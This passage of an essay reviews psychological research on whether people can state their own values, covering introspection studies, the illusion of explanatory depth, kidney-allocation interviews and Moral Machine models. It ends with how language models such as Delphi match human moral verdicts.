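Choice blindness is part of a longer debate about whether people know why they make the choices they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In their view, someone who explains a choice infers a plausible reason for it, then reports that reason as though she had observed it guiding the choice.

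In one experiment, 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings and picked the one they thought was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson also discuss experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley that are closer to morality. The more people overhear what sounds like an epileptic seizure in another room, the less likely any one of them is to go and help. Latané and Darley asked participants, in every way they could think of, whether the presence of others had influenced them, and participants kept saying no. (They had a motive to deny it, since it is embarrassing to have left someone in distress for such a trivial reason.)

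People also reported influences that didn't exist. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, but 86% of those who read the description said it had made the passage more powerful.

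Nisbett and Nancy Bellows designed a more ambitious test, in which participants read a long file on a woman applying to be a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied whether she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated the woman and said how each of these five facts had affected their ratings. The effects they reported correlated with the real ones at 0.94 for her intelligence, but at −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic she would be and 0.11 for how flexible she would be. Observers who had never seen the file, and guessed how such facts would affect their own ratings, were about as accurate on every rating. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the participants had been guessing too. They proposed that a report should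 count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

This is a sensible standard, but the experiment applied it poorly. Each correlation compares averages for five facts, so it rests on five points. Averaging also hides individual self-knowledge, such as that of a participant who was unusually intolerant of clumsiness and knew it. Critics who reanalysed the data with different statistical tests found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own processes. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

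The stocking and seizure studies still show that people can be completely unaware of something that affects their judgment. But nobody values a stocking for its place on the table, and few people would want a machine to care less about someone having a seizure because other people could hear the seizure too. Someone writing a specification would be right to leave these influences out. People can therefore be unaware of what sways their judgments without being ignorant of their values.

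Nisbett and Wilson also asked why guessing at one's reasons feels like observing them. They proposed that people feel certain when only a few possible causes come to mind and those causes are noticeable and plausible. This could produce the error Yudkowsky describes. If "it hurts people" is the only reason that occurs to someone, and it is a good one, she may feel sure that it is her whole principle. Nisbett and Wilson had no experiment to support this part of their account and invited readers to check it by introspection, even though their own paper questioned how reliable introspection is.

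### Rating, explaining and rating again

To test the underestimation claim, researchers need to know how well people expect to explain something before they try, because a person can give a wrong explanation without having expected to give a good one. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published a method for measuring these expectations, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes it step by step.

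Rozenblit and Keil tested how well people judge their own understanding of how things work. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated their understanding of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next, and then rated their understanding again. They also answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. On average, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, someone who rates her understanding of zips at 5, writes two vague sentences about teeth locking together, and then lowers her rating to 3 has shown an illusion of two points.

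The illusion doesn't affect all knowledge equally. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, report that in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments it was much smaller for facts, such as capital cities, and for narratives, such as film plots. It was absent for procedures, such as how to cook pasta. A person can run through a recipe or a plot in her head and notice where she gets stuck, but she can use a zip every morning without knowing how the slider works.

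Moral knowledge could resemble knowledge of a procedure or knowledge of how a device works. A person who settles moral questions by working through a list of duties knows a procedure, and she should be able to tell how well she knows it. But most moral verdicts seem to arrive without any such list. People use the concept of fairness daily and find that it works, much as they do with a zip, so they rarely discover that they can't explain how. They are therefore likely to overestimate how well they understand fairness, though this argument rests only on the resemblance between the two cases.

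### What the ratings measure

The question "Do you understand how a stapler works?" could be about the spring and the metal plate, or about how to staple two sheets together. People who took it to be about using a stapler when they first rated themselves, and about the mechanism after they had written an explanation, would lower their ratings without having been wrong.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this with 83 students. Some rated their general understanding of devices, as in the original experiments, while others were told to rate how well they understood the physical workings. The clearer instructions reduced the illusion considerably for a zip and eliminated it for a hand-operated air pump. In *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, Zemla and Corral (2024) showed 329 students photographs of 41 devices. Students who saw the devices whole rated their understanding at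 5.37 out of 7 on average, and those who saw them with their parts exposed rated it at 4.22.

Ambiguity probably doesn't fully explain the illusion. Rozenblit and Keil's participants read a detailed example of a mechanical explanation before they rated anything, so they should have known which kind of understanding they were being asked about. Zemla and Corral also note that the illusion occurs with earthquakes and tides, which people do not operate.

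The same ambiguity affects claims about values. A person who says she knows perfectly well what fairness is may mean that she can recognise an unfair division of a cake, which is probably true. An engineer who needs a definition may think she is claiming she could supply one. Some apparent overconfidence about values could come from two people using "know" in different senses, though the misunderstanding would still cause trouble for the engineer.

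Failing at a hard explanation seems to make people more modest in general, so a lower second rating may not mean that they have found a particular gap in their knowledge. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked 240 people to rate their knowledge of six devices, explain one, and rate all six again. People lowered their ratings of the device they had explained, but also of devices they had not. In other comparisons, people who had tried to explain how a zip works said they knew less about how snow forms. Two further experiments, with 327 and 264 people, included groups that explained nothing, so rating things twice doesn't account for the effect. A drop in ratings after somebody tries to define "wrong" would therefore not show that she had learned anything about wrongness in particular.

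### Policies, arguments and an untried moral version

This research has come closest to morality in studying political policies. The psychologist Philip Fernbach and his colleagues asked Americans about policies such as imposing sanctions on Iran, raising the retirement age, introducing a flat tax, paying teachers by merit, and setting up a trading system for carbon emissions (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2013). Participants rated how well they understood a policy. Some then explained how it would work, and others listed reasons for their position on it. According to Zemla and Corral, explaining the policy significantly lowered people's ratings, but listing reasons did not.

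That contrast matters for moral judgment because people usually defend a moral view by giving reasons. Someone can list many reasons against cruelty without ever having to say where discipline ends and cruelty begins, and would finish as confident as they started. Writing a specification is more like explaining a mechanism, because each step has to lead to the next without relying on the reader to fill gaps.

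Fernbach and colleagues also found that people's positions became more moderate after they explained a policy, but this finding has not held up well. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiments in 2021 with about 1,000 people, who again rated their understanding lower after explaining, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. The loss of confidence also spread from one policy to another in an unpublished study by Roeder and Nelson, which Meyers and colleagues describe. After explaining a flat tax, people reported understanding less about merit pay for teachers.

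Matthew Fisher and Keil extended the method to arguments. Gaviria and Corredor report that people tend to overestimate the quality of their arguments more on policy issues they consider important. Moral issues are often the ones people consider most important, so the illusion might be large there. People might also inflate their ratings on moral issues because everybody is supposed to know right from wrong. The evidence for this second idea is mixed. Gaviria and Corredor had earlier found larger illusions for topics that people thought they ought to understand, but in their 2024 experiment on national history, with 255 students, the desirability of the knowledge had no direct effect on the illusion.

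Expertise may not protect people either. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) argue that scientists generally believe they understand more than they do. They give the example of Isaac Newton, who in the 1690s correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was the most probable but then gave a wrong verbal explanation. That explanation would have led to wrong answers on slightly different versions of the problem. A moral principle can likewise fit the verdict it was meant to explain but give the wrong verdict on the next case. Shiffrin and colleagues also list the belief that one can describe causes simply among common illusions. This is very close to the underestimation claim, but their essay does not measure how common the belief is.

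None of the experiments in Gaviria and Corredor's overview asked about a moral concept such as fairness or harm, so the case for an illusion of moral depth rests on analogy with zips and tax policy. A direct test would be easy to run. Participants would write a one-page rule for, say, "unfair" and predict how often a stranger using it would reach their own verdicts on fifty new cases. A stranger would then apply the rule, and the researchers would compare expected and actual agreement. Unlike a second rating, this comparison would measure how good the explanation was. The same people should also write a page on "uncomfortable" or "funny", since they might be just as overconfident about those.

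### Professionals who overstated their complexity

Older research on expert judgment suggests the opposite. Researchers asked clinical psychologists to diagnose patients from their scores on a personality test, and stockbrokers to assess shares from figures such as growth potential and earnings. After each expert had judged many cases, the researchers used statistical regression to estimate how much each piece of information had counted, known as its attribute weight. They then asked the experts what weights they had used.

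Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed these studies in 1971 and concluded that the experts had poor insight into their own judgments. The experts typically overestimated the importance of minor cues and underestimated how heavily they relied on a few major ones. A broker might sincerely say that eight indicators mattered to her when two were enough to predict nearly all her assessments.

These people thought their judgments were more complicated than they were, which is the opposite of what the underestimation claim implies. They may have had special reasons to overestimate, since a professional's training covers many indicators and a broker who admits to using two looks careless. People can also overestimate how many things they consider and still underestimate how hard it would be to write them down. The broker with eight indicators might think she could explain her method in five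 minutes. Even so, the finding counts against any general tendency to see one's own judgment as simpler than it is.

The finding has weaknesses. When two cues rise and fall together, regression can give most of the weight to one, making an expert who used both seem to have exaggerated the other's importance. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty later found that many students who couldn't state their own weights accurately could pick them out of a set that included other people's. Nisbett and Wilson found it striking that the experts had any insight at all, and suggested that the psychologists and brokers were remembering instructions from their textbooks.

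Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, make a more basic criticism. Self-insight researchers in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everybody multiplies each attribute by its weight and adds up the results, as in the additive formula for moral features, but people often take shortcuts. Morris and colleagues also object that most of the samples were small groups of undergraduates, whose choices had no consequences for them.

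To see why the assumption matters, suppose a renter gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20. On a scale from 0 to 1, home A scores 0.5 for size and 0 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.3 for size and 1 for its kitchen.

| How the renter chooses | Home A | Home B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs everything and adds | 0.375 | 0.425 | B |
| Looks only at size | 0.5 | 0.3 | A |
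| Treats size and kitchen as equally important | 0.5 | 1.3 | B |
| Notes only which home is better on each attribute, then adds the weights | 0.75 | 0.20 | A |

If the renter uses the last method, she chooses A. A researcher who assumed that she weights every feature and adds up the results would conclude that size matters to her more than five times as much as the kitchen, because otherwise she would have chosen B. If she correctly reported her weights as 0.75 for size and 0.20 for the kitchen, a ratio of less than four to one, the researcher would count her report as a mistake.

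### A hundred choices between homes or films

Morris and colleagues designed their own experiments to avoid this problem. Each participant made 100 choices, either between two homes to rent or between two films, with nine attributes of each option listed in a table. These included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes, and plot, dialogue and cinematography for the films. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice. They knew to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would be asked about it. The homes were imaginary, but participants who chose between films had to watch the trailer for one they had picked.

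Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute on a 100-point scale. They also read descriptions of the three shortcuts in the table above and said how well each described what they had done. The researchers fitted models to each participant's choices to find the weights and combination of shortcuts that best explained them. Only 40% of participants had used the full method of weighing every attribute and adding the results.

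| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Participants who described their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

People knew their weights very well. About half of those choosing homes had used only one attribute and could get a perfect correlation just by naming it, but leaving these people out lowered the correlations only slightly. Participants knew their method less well. Between 35% and 47% were right about all three shortcuts, compared with about 17% by guessing. Combining correct weights in the wrong way can give the wrong answer, as the renter's choice shows.

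Two more studies applied Nisbett and Wilson's standard by showing each of another 421 people all the choices that one earlier participant had made, and asking them to estimate that person's weights and method. These observers earned more money for better estimates, while the original participants had no such incentive. The observers' estimates of the weights still correlated with the fitted ones at only about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, and they were less accurate than the original participants about both the weights and the method. The five studies had 1,144 participants in total, and the people who had made the choices consistently knew things about those choices that observers couldn't work out.

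This result surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home experiments to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their mean prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, with an average of 0.32. However, the experts' prediction that 36% of participants would describe the method correctly was almost exactly right.

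These experiments are by far the best evidence against the view that people have little insight into how they make choices. They were larger than most earlier experiments, allowed for different ways of choosing, and compared each person's report with that person's own choices instead of comparing averages. They do not prove that people introspected. A participant could have remembered how she chose a flat last year, or already known that she hates traffic. These explanations are less likely, though, because experience with renting homes or choosing films did not make people more accurate, and observers who resembled the participant in traits such as age and background did no better than other observers.

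Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues tested whether traits including reasoning ability and self-rated insight into oneself predicted a person's accuracy, and none did. So a person's general sense that she knows her own mind is a poor guide to whether she does, even in a task where most people do quite well.

These results are compatible with the stocking study because they concern different kinds of influence. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that were on the screen and that people would think it reasonable to care about, whereas Nisbett and Wilson asked about influences that seemed too silly to mention. People may know well how they weigh the things they are considering and still have no idea what else affects them. Nisbett and Wilson did expect people to be accurate when the causes were obvious and plausible, but they were wrong to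 expect observers to be equally accurate.

The table of attributes is the most important limitation for the question of specifying values. The researchers had already decided which nine features mattered and put a number on each, so participants never had to come up with "traffic nearby" or say what makes a kitchen good. Choosing and defining features is a large part of writing a specification, and the dialogue about worthwhile happiness goes wrong at this step. In the experiments by Cushman, Young and Hauser, where people had no such list, they could state the principle about intended harm only 32% of the time.

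The task may also have encouraged people to choose in simple ways that are easy to report, because the choices were repetitive and had low stakes. The models assumed that no attribute changes the weight of another, and supplementary analyses suggested that this was roughly true of the participants' choices. It might not be true of moral choices, where consent can remove most of the objection to an injury. Nobody has shown that people can report such interactions as accurately as they report weights.

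### Do the results carry over to moral choices?

Morris and colleagues did not test moral decisions, and they warn that people may have reasons to hide or ignore what drives their choices about other people. The allocation of donated kidneys is a good moral case to examine because it resembles the choice between homes in form. Someone has to choose between two patients who differ on a few attributes.

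Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about which patients should receive kidneys. Each interviewee imagined being a community member on a hospital committee that was designing new rules for allocating kidneys. They first said which facts about a patient should count, then chose between patients in three pairs, explaining their thinking aloud. The patients differed in the years of life they would gain from a transplant, their number of dependents, obesity, time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards, and past serious crimes.

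At the end of the interview, interviewees saw descriptions of five ways of deciding, such as following one's gut or using if-then rules. Many said that giving each feature a weight and adding up the weights came closest to what they had done. When asked for the weights, they could say which features counted for more but could not give precise amounts. One described weighing the chance of a successful transplant "more heavily than other factors" and giving less weight to things less directly related to success, such as dependents.

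A ranking of factors by importance is not enough to predict many choices. Suppose someone choosing between two patients ranks years of life above dependents. On scales from 0 to 1, patient A scores 0.3 higher on years, and patient B scores 0.5 higher on dependents. If the weights are 0.6 for years and 0.4 for dependents, B wins by 0.20 to 0.18. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, A wins by 0.27 to 0.05. Both sets of weights fit the ranking, so a machine given only the ranking couldn't predict which patient this person would choose.

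This looks worse than the performance of Morris's participants, but the comparison isn't fair. The home-choosers marked a 100-point scale and had just made 100 choices. The interviewees had made only three and had to produce numbers in conversation. They might have done well with a scale. The interviews show what rankings people can state, but not whether those rankings were accurate, because three choices are far too few to fit anyone's weights.

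The interviews suggest that moral weights are more complicated than those in the home experiments. Ten of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or otherwise weighed a feature nonlinearly. For some, having dependents mattered but having two instead of one did not. Others cared about time on the waiting list mainly once it approached five years, because they had learned that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Two described an interaction, saying that dependents counted only if the children or the patient was young. People could describe these complications quite clearly when they came up in a choice between two particular patients. Keswani and colleagues found that the reasons people gave for individual choices revealed more about how they decided than their descriptions of a general strategy did.

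Some interviewees also changed their minds as they talked. One had said that the hours a patient could work shouldn't matter, but when comparing two patients began to treat working hours as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Four of the 20 revised an opinion in this way, and six said they lacked confidence in their decisions. Keswani and colleagues had deliberately included two pairs of patients on which people in an earlier study often gave different answers on different days. If people partly work out what they value while they deliberate, they have no settled weight to report beforehand, however good their introspection is.

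At the start of the interviews, people named the relevant facts without a list. Nearly everyone thought of age. Only three brought up a patient's lifestyle unprompted, but another eight said past smoking or drinking was relevant once the interviewer asked about it. Some of those eight might have thought of it later, and agreeing with a suggestion is easier than having the idea. But if they had written their rule for allocating kidneys before that question, it would probably have left out something they themselves thought should count.

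## How complex people's moral judgments prove to be when modelled

Interviews reveal only what people can put into words. Researchers can also collect a very large number of moral choices and look for the shortest formula that reproduces them. If the formula needs only a few weights, the part of morality those choices cover is simple, even if nobody can state the weights.

The largest collection of this kind comes from the Moral Machine, an online game in which players decide what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. Each dilemma is a forced pairwise comparison, meaning the player must choose one of two options. One side of the road might have a girl, an old woman and a dog, and the other a baby in a pushchair, a woman and a dog. There are twenty kinds of character, including doctors, athletes, homeless people, criminals and cats. The dilemmas also vary in whether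 the pedestrians are crossing legally and whether the car must swerve to spare them. According to *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (2023), 1.3 million people from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions.

### Adding up the characters

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, analysed the 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They started with an additive formula. Each kind of character has a value *u*ᵢ, and a group with *n*ᵢ characters of each kind is worth

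*V* = *u*₁*n*₁ + *u*₂*n*₂ + … + *u*₂₀*n*₂₀ + λ₁*f*₁ + λ₂*f*₂.

The last two terms stand for moral rules. *f*₁ is 1 if the car would have to swerve to save the group, *f*₂ is 1 if the group is crossing illegally, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the penalties. Players are more likely to save the group with the higher value, and the probability depends on the difference:

*P*(save left) = exp(*V*left) / (exp(*V*left) + exp(*V*right)).

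In the model, two groups of equal value each have a 50% chance of being saved. If one group is worth one point more, its chance rises to 73%, and with two points more it rises to 88%. The model has 22 numbers to estimate, one for each kind of character and one for each rule.

Agrawal and colleagues then trained a neural network on the same facts about each dilemma. It had over 3,000 parameters and could combine the facts in any way that helped predict people's choices. If the network predicted choices much better than the formula, those choices would have to follow patterns the formula leaves out. The team fitted every model to about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest.

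| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The two rules alone | 63.0% |
| Summed values of the characters | 71.9% |
| Both combined (22 weights) | 75.6% |
| The same, plus rules for six kinds of contrast | 76.0% |
| Final hand-built model (about 210 weights) | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Ceiling | 80.4% |

The ceiling is the accuracy of predicting, for each dilemma, whichever answer most people gave. It is well below 100% because players disagree: if 70% of them save the girl, the best possible prediction is wrong about the other 30%. The true ceiling is probably lower than 80.4%, since Agrawal and colleagues calculated that figure from the same choices being predicted. For example, if only one person answered a dilemma, that person's answer is always predicted correctly.

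Guessing would be right half the time, so the network beats guessing by 26.8 percentage points and the 22-weight formula beats it by 25.6. Much larger networks don't seem to do much better. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a network with 104,000 parameters on a different selection of Moral Machine choices, and it reached 77.1% accuracy.

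### What the formula gets backwards

To improve the formula, Agrawal and colleagues looked for dilemmas where its predictions differed from the network's. Comparing it directly with the data would have been less reliable, because in a collection this large, many of the largest mismatches are flukes. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 players apparently chose to kill four people instead of a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas only 11% to 26% chose to kill the people. The network had learned from all the similar cases at once and was less affected by any one of them.

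The largest disagreements involved a person crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal crossing legally on the other side. An earlier version of the work, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), gives the example of a pregnant woman and a cat. In the data, 77.9% of players saved the woman, while the network predicted 79.7% and the additive formula predicted 41.1%.

Some invented weights show how this happens. Suppose a woman is worth 1.2 and a cat 0.3, and the penalties are 0.8 for crossing illegally and 0.5 for needing the car to swerve. The woman's side is worth 1.2 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.1, less than the cat's 0.3, so the formula gives her a 40% chance of being spared. Each penalty may be about right for choices between two people. But players mostly disregard both when the alternative is to kill a person to save a cat, an interaction of the kind Kagan described.

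Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favours humans in any dilemma between humans and animals, and rules for five similar contrasts, such as old against young and a larger group against a smaller one. In later rounds they added finer contrasts, such as doctors against other people, and combined them with the crossing signal and the path of the car. They stopped when the model predicted as well as the network, by which point it had about 210 weights.

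An automatic search did much worse than the formula with six hand-picked contrasts. A statistical program started with 1,562 features, including pairs and triples of the original ones, and discarded those that had no clear effect. The remaining 181 predicted 75.8% of choices. The program could not find "humans against animals", because whether a dilemma fits that description depends on all twenty kinds of character at once. That makes it at least a twenty-way interaction among the original features, even though English can express it in three words. How complicated people's choices look therefore depends heavily on the vocabulary available for describing them.

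### Three exceptions

The rule that favours humans over animals improved the model overall but caused new mistakes when the human was a criminal. Agrawal and colleagues suspected that players did not give criminals the protection they gave other people. They tested this and two other suspected effects in experiments with about 2,000 new participants, after registering their predictions.

In the first experiment, people chose between saving a dog and saving a human. Depending on the traffic signal and the path of the car, 63% to 78% saved a criminal, compared with 79% to 91% for a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. All 18 comparisons were statistically significant. The model already gave criminals a low value, but that did not explain the difference, so it also needed an exception to the rule about humans.

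The second effect concerned children who cross illegally. In the Moral Machine data, when the car was heading for a girl who was crossing illegally and the alternative was to hit an old woman, 66% of players saved the girl. When the same ordinary woman joined each side, only 53% saved the girl's side. The additive formula treats these two dilemmas alike, since the extra woman adds the same value to both sides. If the girl was crossing legally, the two figures were almost equal, at 89% and 87%. Players seem to have excused children who were on their own but not children with an adult who should have known better. In the experiment, three of the four differences that the team had predicted were significant. (One supplementary table lists the experiment's results with the two conditions the other way round from the text, apparently because of a labelling mistake.)

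The third effect appeared when no signal showed who had the right of way. In the choice between a woman and a man, 55% of players saved the woman when she was in the car's path, close to the 50% midpoint between her rates for legal and illegal crossing. When the man was in the car's path, only 14% saved him, well below his midpoint of 25%, so players treated him almost as if he were breaking the law. The same thing happened to large people when the alternative was an athlete, so in both cases players resolved the doubt against the person they already valued less. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that this is motivated reasoning, in which people interpret an unclear fact to support the choice they want to make, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

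### How much a one-point gap matters

One could read these results as evidence that moral judgment is fairly simple. Going from 22 weights to about 210 improved the predictions by only 1.2 points. Even 210 weights, written to three decimal places, take up only about 300 bytes, less than a third of what Yudkowsky imagined for worthwhile happiness.

But the 22 weights left out interactions that the researchers had not included at the start and found only with the help of a network trained on millions of choices. The game's designers had used the six broad contrasts to generate dilemmas, but nobody had listed the exceptions for criminals and for unaccompanied children. On this reading, the results fit the pattern of the Outcome Pump story, because each repair exposed another case that the rule got wrong.

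Which reading matters more depends on the purpose of the model. The 22 weights could be enough for a sociologist who wants to know roughly what the public thinks. Someone who lets the model make decisions should worry more about the interactions, because average accuracy depends only on how often the model is wrong, not on how bad its errors are. Suppose that one dilemma in a hundred resembles the one with the pregnant woman and the cat. A model that gets those dilemmas backwards correctly predicts 22% of the choices in them instead of 78%, which lowers its overall accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points. A car that always saved the side with the higher score would kill the woman every time, and its designers could not tell this from the overall accuracy of 75.6%.

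Average accuracy also covers only the kinds of dilemma that the game produces, so a rule's score doesn't suffer if the rule would be disastrous elsewhere. Because Agrawal and colleagues stopped when their model matched the network, they could not have found an exception too rare for the network to learn.

Some interactions, however, do not belong in a specification. Excusing a child who crosses against the lights is easy to defend, and many legal systems do something similar, but few players would defend treating a man as a lawbreaker because they would prefer to save the woman. A model without that second interaction would predict choices slightly worse but might represent people's values better. Some of the complexity in the 210 weights is therefore probably bias, though it is impossible to tell how much from the choices alone.

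### A fixed menu

The designers had already decided which facts could matter, as in the experiments on homes and films. A player cannot ask whether the old man is somebody's carer or what the criminal did, so a model of these choices needs no weight for either. The models therefore capture only the complexity of judgments about twenty characters, a signal and a direction of travel.

*A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (2025) started instead from situations that people had posted on an internet forum to ask strangers whether they had behaved badly. Participants spent more than 1,300 hours sorting them, and the researchers arrived at 29 kinds of dilemma under six themes. Causing harm on purpose and causing it by accident, for example, are separate kinds. The only question in the Moral Machine is who dies, whereas each of these 29 kinds would need its own list of relevant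 facts.

A missing feature is hard to make up for with more data. Keswani and colleagues simulated decision-makers and fitted a model to their choices to learn their preferences. Some decision-makers used features that the model did not include, or interactions that it could not represent. Others followed a small decision tree, while the model could only add up weighted features. The best available weighted sum still made a relatively large number of errors, even when an algorithm had picked the questions expected to be most informative.

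### From the crowd to one person

The Moral Machine figures describe players as a group, and a group can look quite different from its members. If half the players always saved the younger people and the other half always saved whoever was crossing legally, a model fitted to all their choices would give moderate weight to both age and legality. That model would describe none of the players, and its errors would look like noise even though each player followed one simple rule. Pooling can also make people look simpler than they are, because exceptions that only a few people make disappear in the average. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues report that Moral Machine players often disagree about whether a consideration counts for or against saving someone, while people who choose between kidney patients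 disagree mostly about how much it counts.

Few players answered enough questions to reveal their individual values. The game presented 13 dilemmas per session, and *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* used data from 51,122 people who answered all 13 and played only once. Thirteen either-or answers can distinguish at most 2¹³ = 8,192 sets of values, far too few to determine 22 weights for each person.

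Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted separate models to people who had answered more questions, and tested each model on choices by the same person that were left out of the fitting. One type of model was a plain weighted sum. The other added a squared term for each feature, so that, for instance, the tenth extra year of life could count for less than the first.

| Choices between | People | Choices per person | Weighted sum | With squared terms |
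|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 77 | 480 | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| Recipients of donated food | 19 | 45 | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| Groups in the Moral Machine | 200 | 69 | 60.1% | 58.6% |

A third model, which allowed every pair of Moral Machine characters to interact, predicted only 58.1% of an individual's choices. Individual players' judgments may still involve interactions that the model had too little data to detect. Twenty kinds of character form 190 pairs, and a model that fits 190 extra weights to 69 answers will mostly fit coincidences. In the pooled data, the neural network predicted choices better than the additive formula only with about 100,000 choices, more than any one person will ever answer.

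The kidney data are a better test because each person made so many choices. Squared terms improved the predictions for 56 of the 77 people. When a question was repeated, people contradicted themselves 6.9% of the time, so no model could predict more than 93.1% of those answers. The weighted sum predicted 89.9% and the model with squared terms 92.5%, which leaves very little for a more complicated model to explain. This is the best evidence so far that one person's moral choices can follow a short formula, although the researchers had again chosen the features and used only five.

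A formula that predicts someone's choices may not describe how the person makes them. When Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people about who should get a kidney, at least eight settled a hard comparison on a single feature, such as years of life gained. Four others gave each patient points for good features and compared the totals. Many ignored a difference that seemed too small to matter. Keswani and colleagues conclude that weighted sums are difficult to justify as models of moral decisions.

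Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, turned such rules into a two-step model. It first converts each fact about a patient into a number, using a curve learned from the person's choices. The curve can be a straight line or jump at a threshold, and its shape can depend on one other fact. The model then adds up the numbers and compares the two patients.

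In two studies, with 15 and 40 participants, this model predicted 90% of each person's choices on average. Plain weighted sums did almost as well, at 90% and 89%, and small neural networks did slightly worse. This is not very surprising, because each feature counts in only one direction. More years of life, for example, never count against a patient. Nearly any sensible rule therefore picks the patient who is better on most features. The rules disagree mainly when important features conflict, which is when a person would most want a machine to follow the right rule.

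For one participant, the two-step model predicted 78% of choices correctly and the weighted sum 76%. In both models, dependents and drinking mattered most and past crimes hardly at all. They differed on extra years of life, which in the two-step model mattered only when a patient had no dependents. The accuracy of both models varied by four or five points depending on which choices the team held back for testing, so a two-point advantage is weak evidence that this person reasons as the two-step model describes.

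Cousins and colleagues could be surer with simulated decision-makers, because they had written the rules themselves. One followed a rule simple enough to state in a sentence, giving a patient one point for gaining more years of life than the other patient, one for having any dependents, and one for having waited more than six years, with some random variation added to the comparison. The two-step model predicted 76% of its choices and recovered both thresholds, while the weighted sum predicted 74% and recovered neither.

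## What language models show about learning human values

The models fitted to Moral Machine and kidney choices all began with a list of features that researchers had drawn up, but a large language model needs no such list. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which includes novels, court judgments, advice columns and arguments about who behaved badly. Predicting such text well requires a lot of information about what people call cruel, fair or kind, though nobody gives the model a definition of these words. Yudkowsky's comparison with cat photographs suggested that a machine might learn values from examples even if nobody could write those values down, and language models are the best test of that idea so far.

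### Matching human verdicts

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online, an early attempt to teach a language model human values. It had trained the model on about 1.7 million moral judgments from crowd workers. Delphi could take some context into account, and called killing a bear wrong but accepted killing one to save your child. Users soon found that adding a pleasant phrase could reverse its verdicts, and that it approved of genocide "if it makes everybody happy".

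General-purpose models then did well without being trained on a special collection of moral verdicts. In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95. Large contrasts between scenarios inflate this correlation, since almost any sensible judge will rate murder as worse than rudeness.

Dilemmas are harder for language models. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, and they favoured inaction more strongly when breaking a rule would have had better results. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice, which did not happen with people. The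 team compared models with and without the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that this training had probably caused the biases. A model may therefore have learned more about human moral judgments than its answers as a chatbot suggest.

Some philosophers think matching verdicts is the wrong test of moral competence. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. All but one asked the models for verdicts, and 52 scored those verdicts against a reference such as crowd workers' answers or expert opinion. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, so there may be no answer key. They add that 66 of the papers used fixed sets of cases, which may be in newer models' training data.

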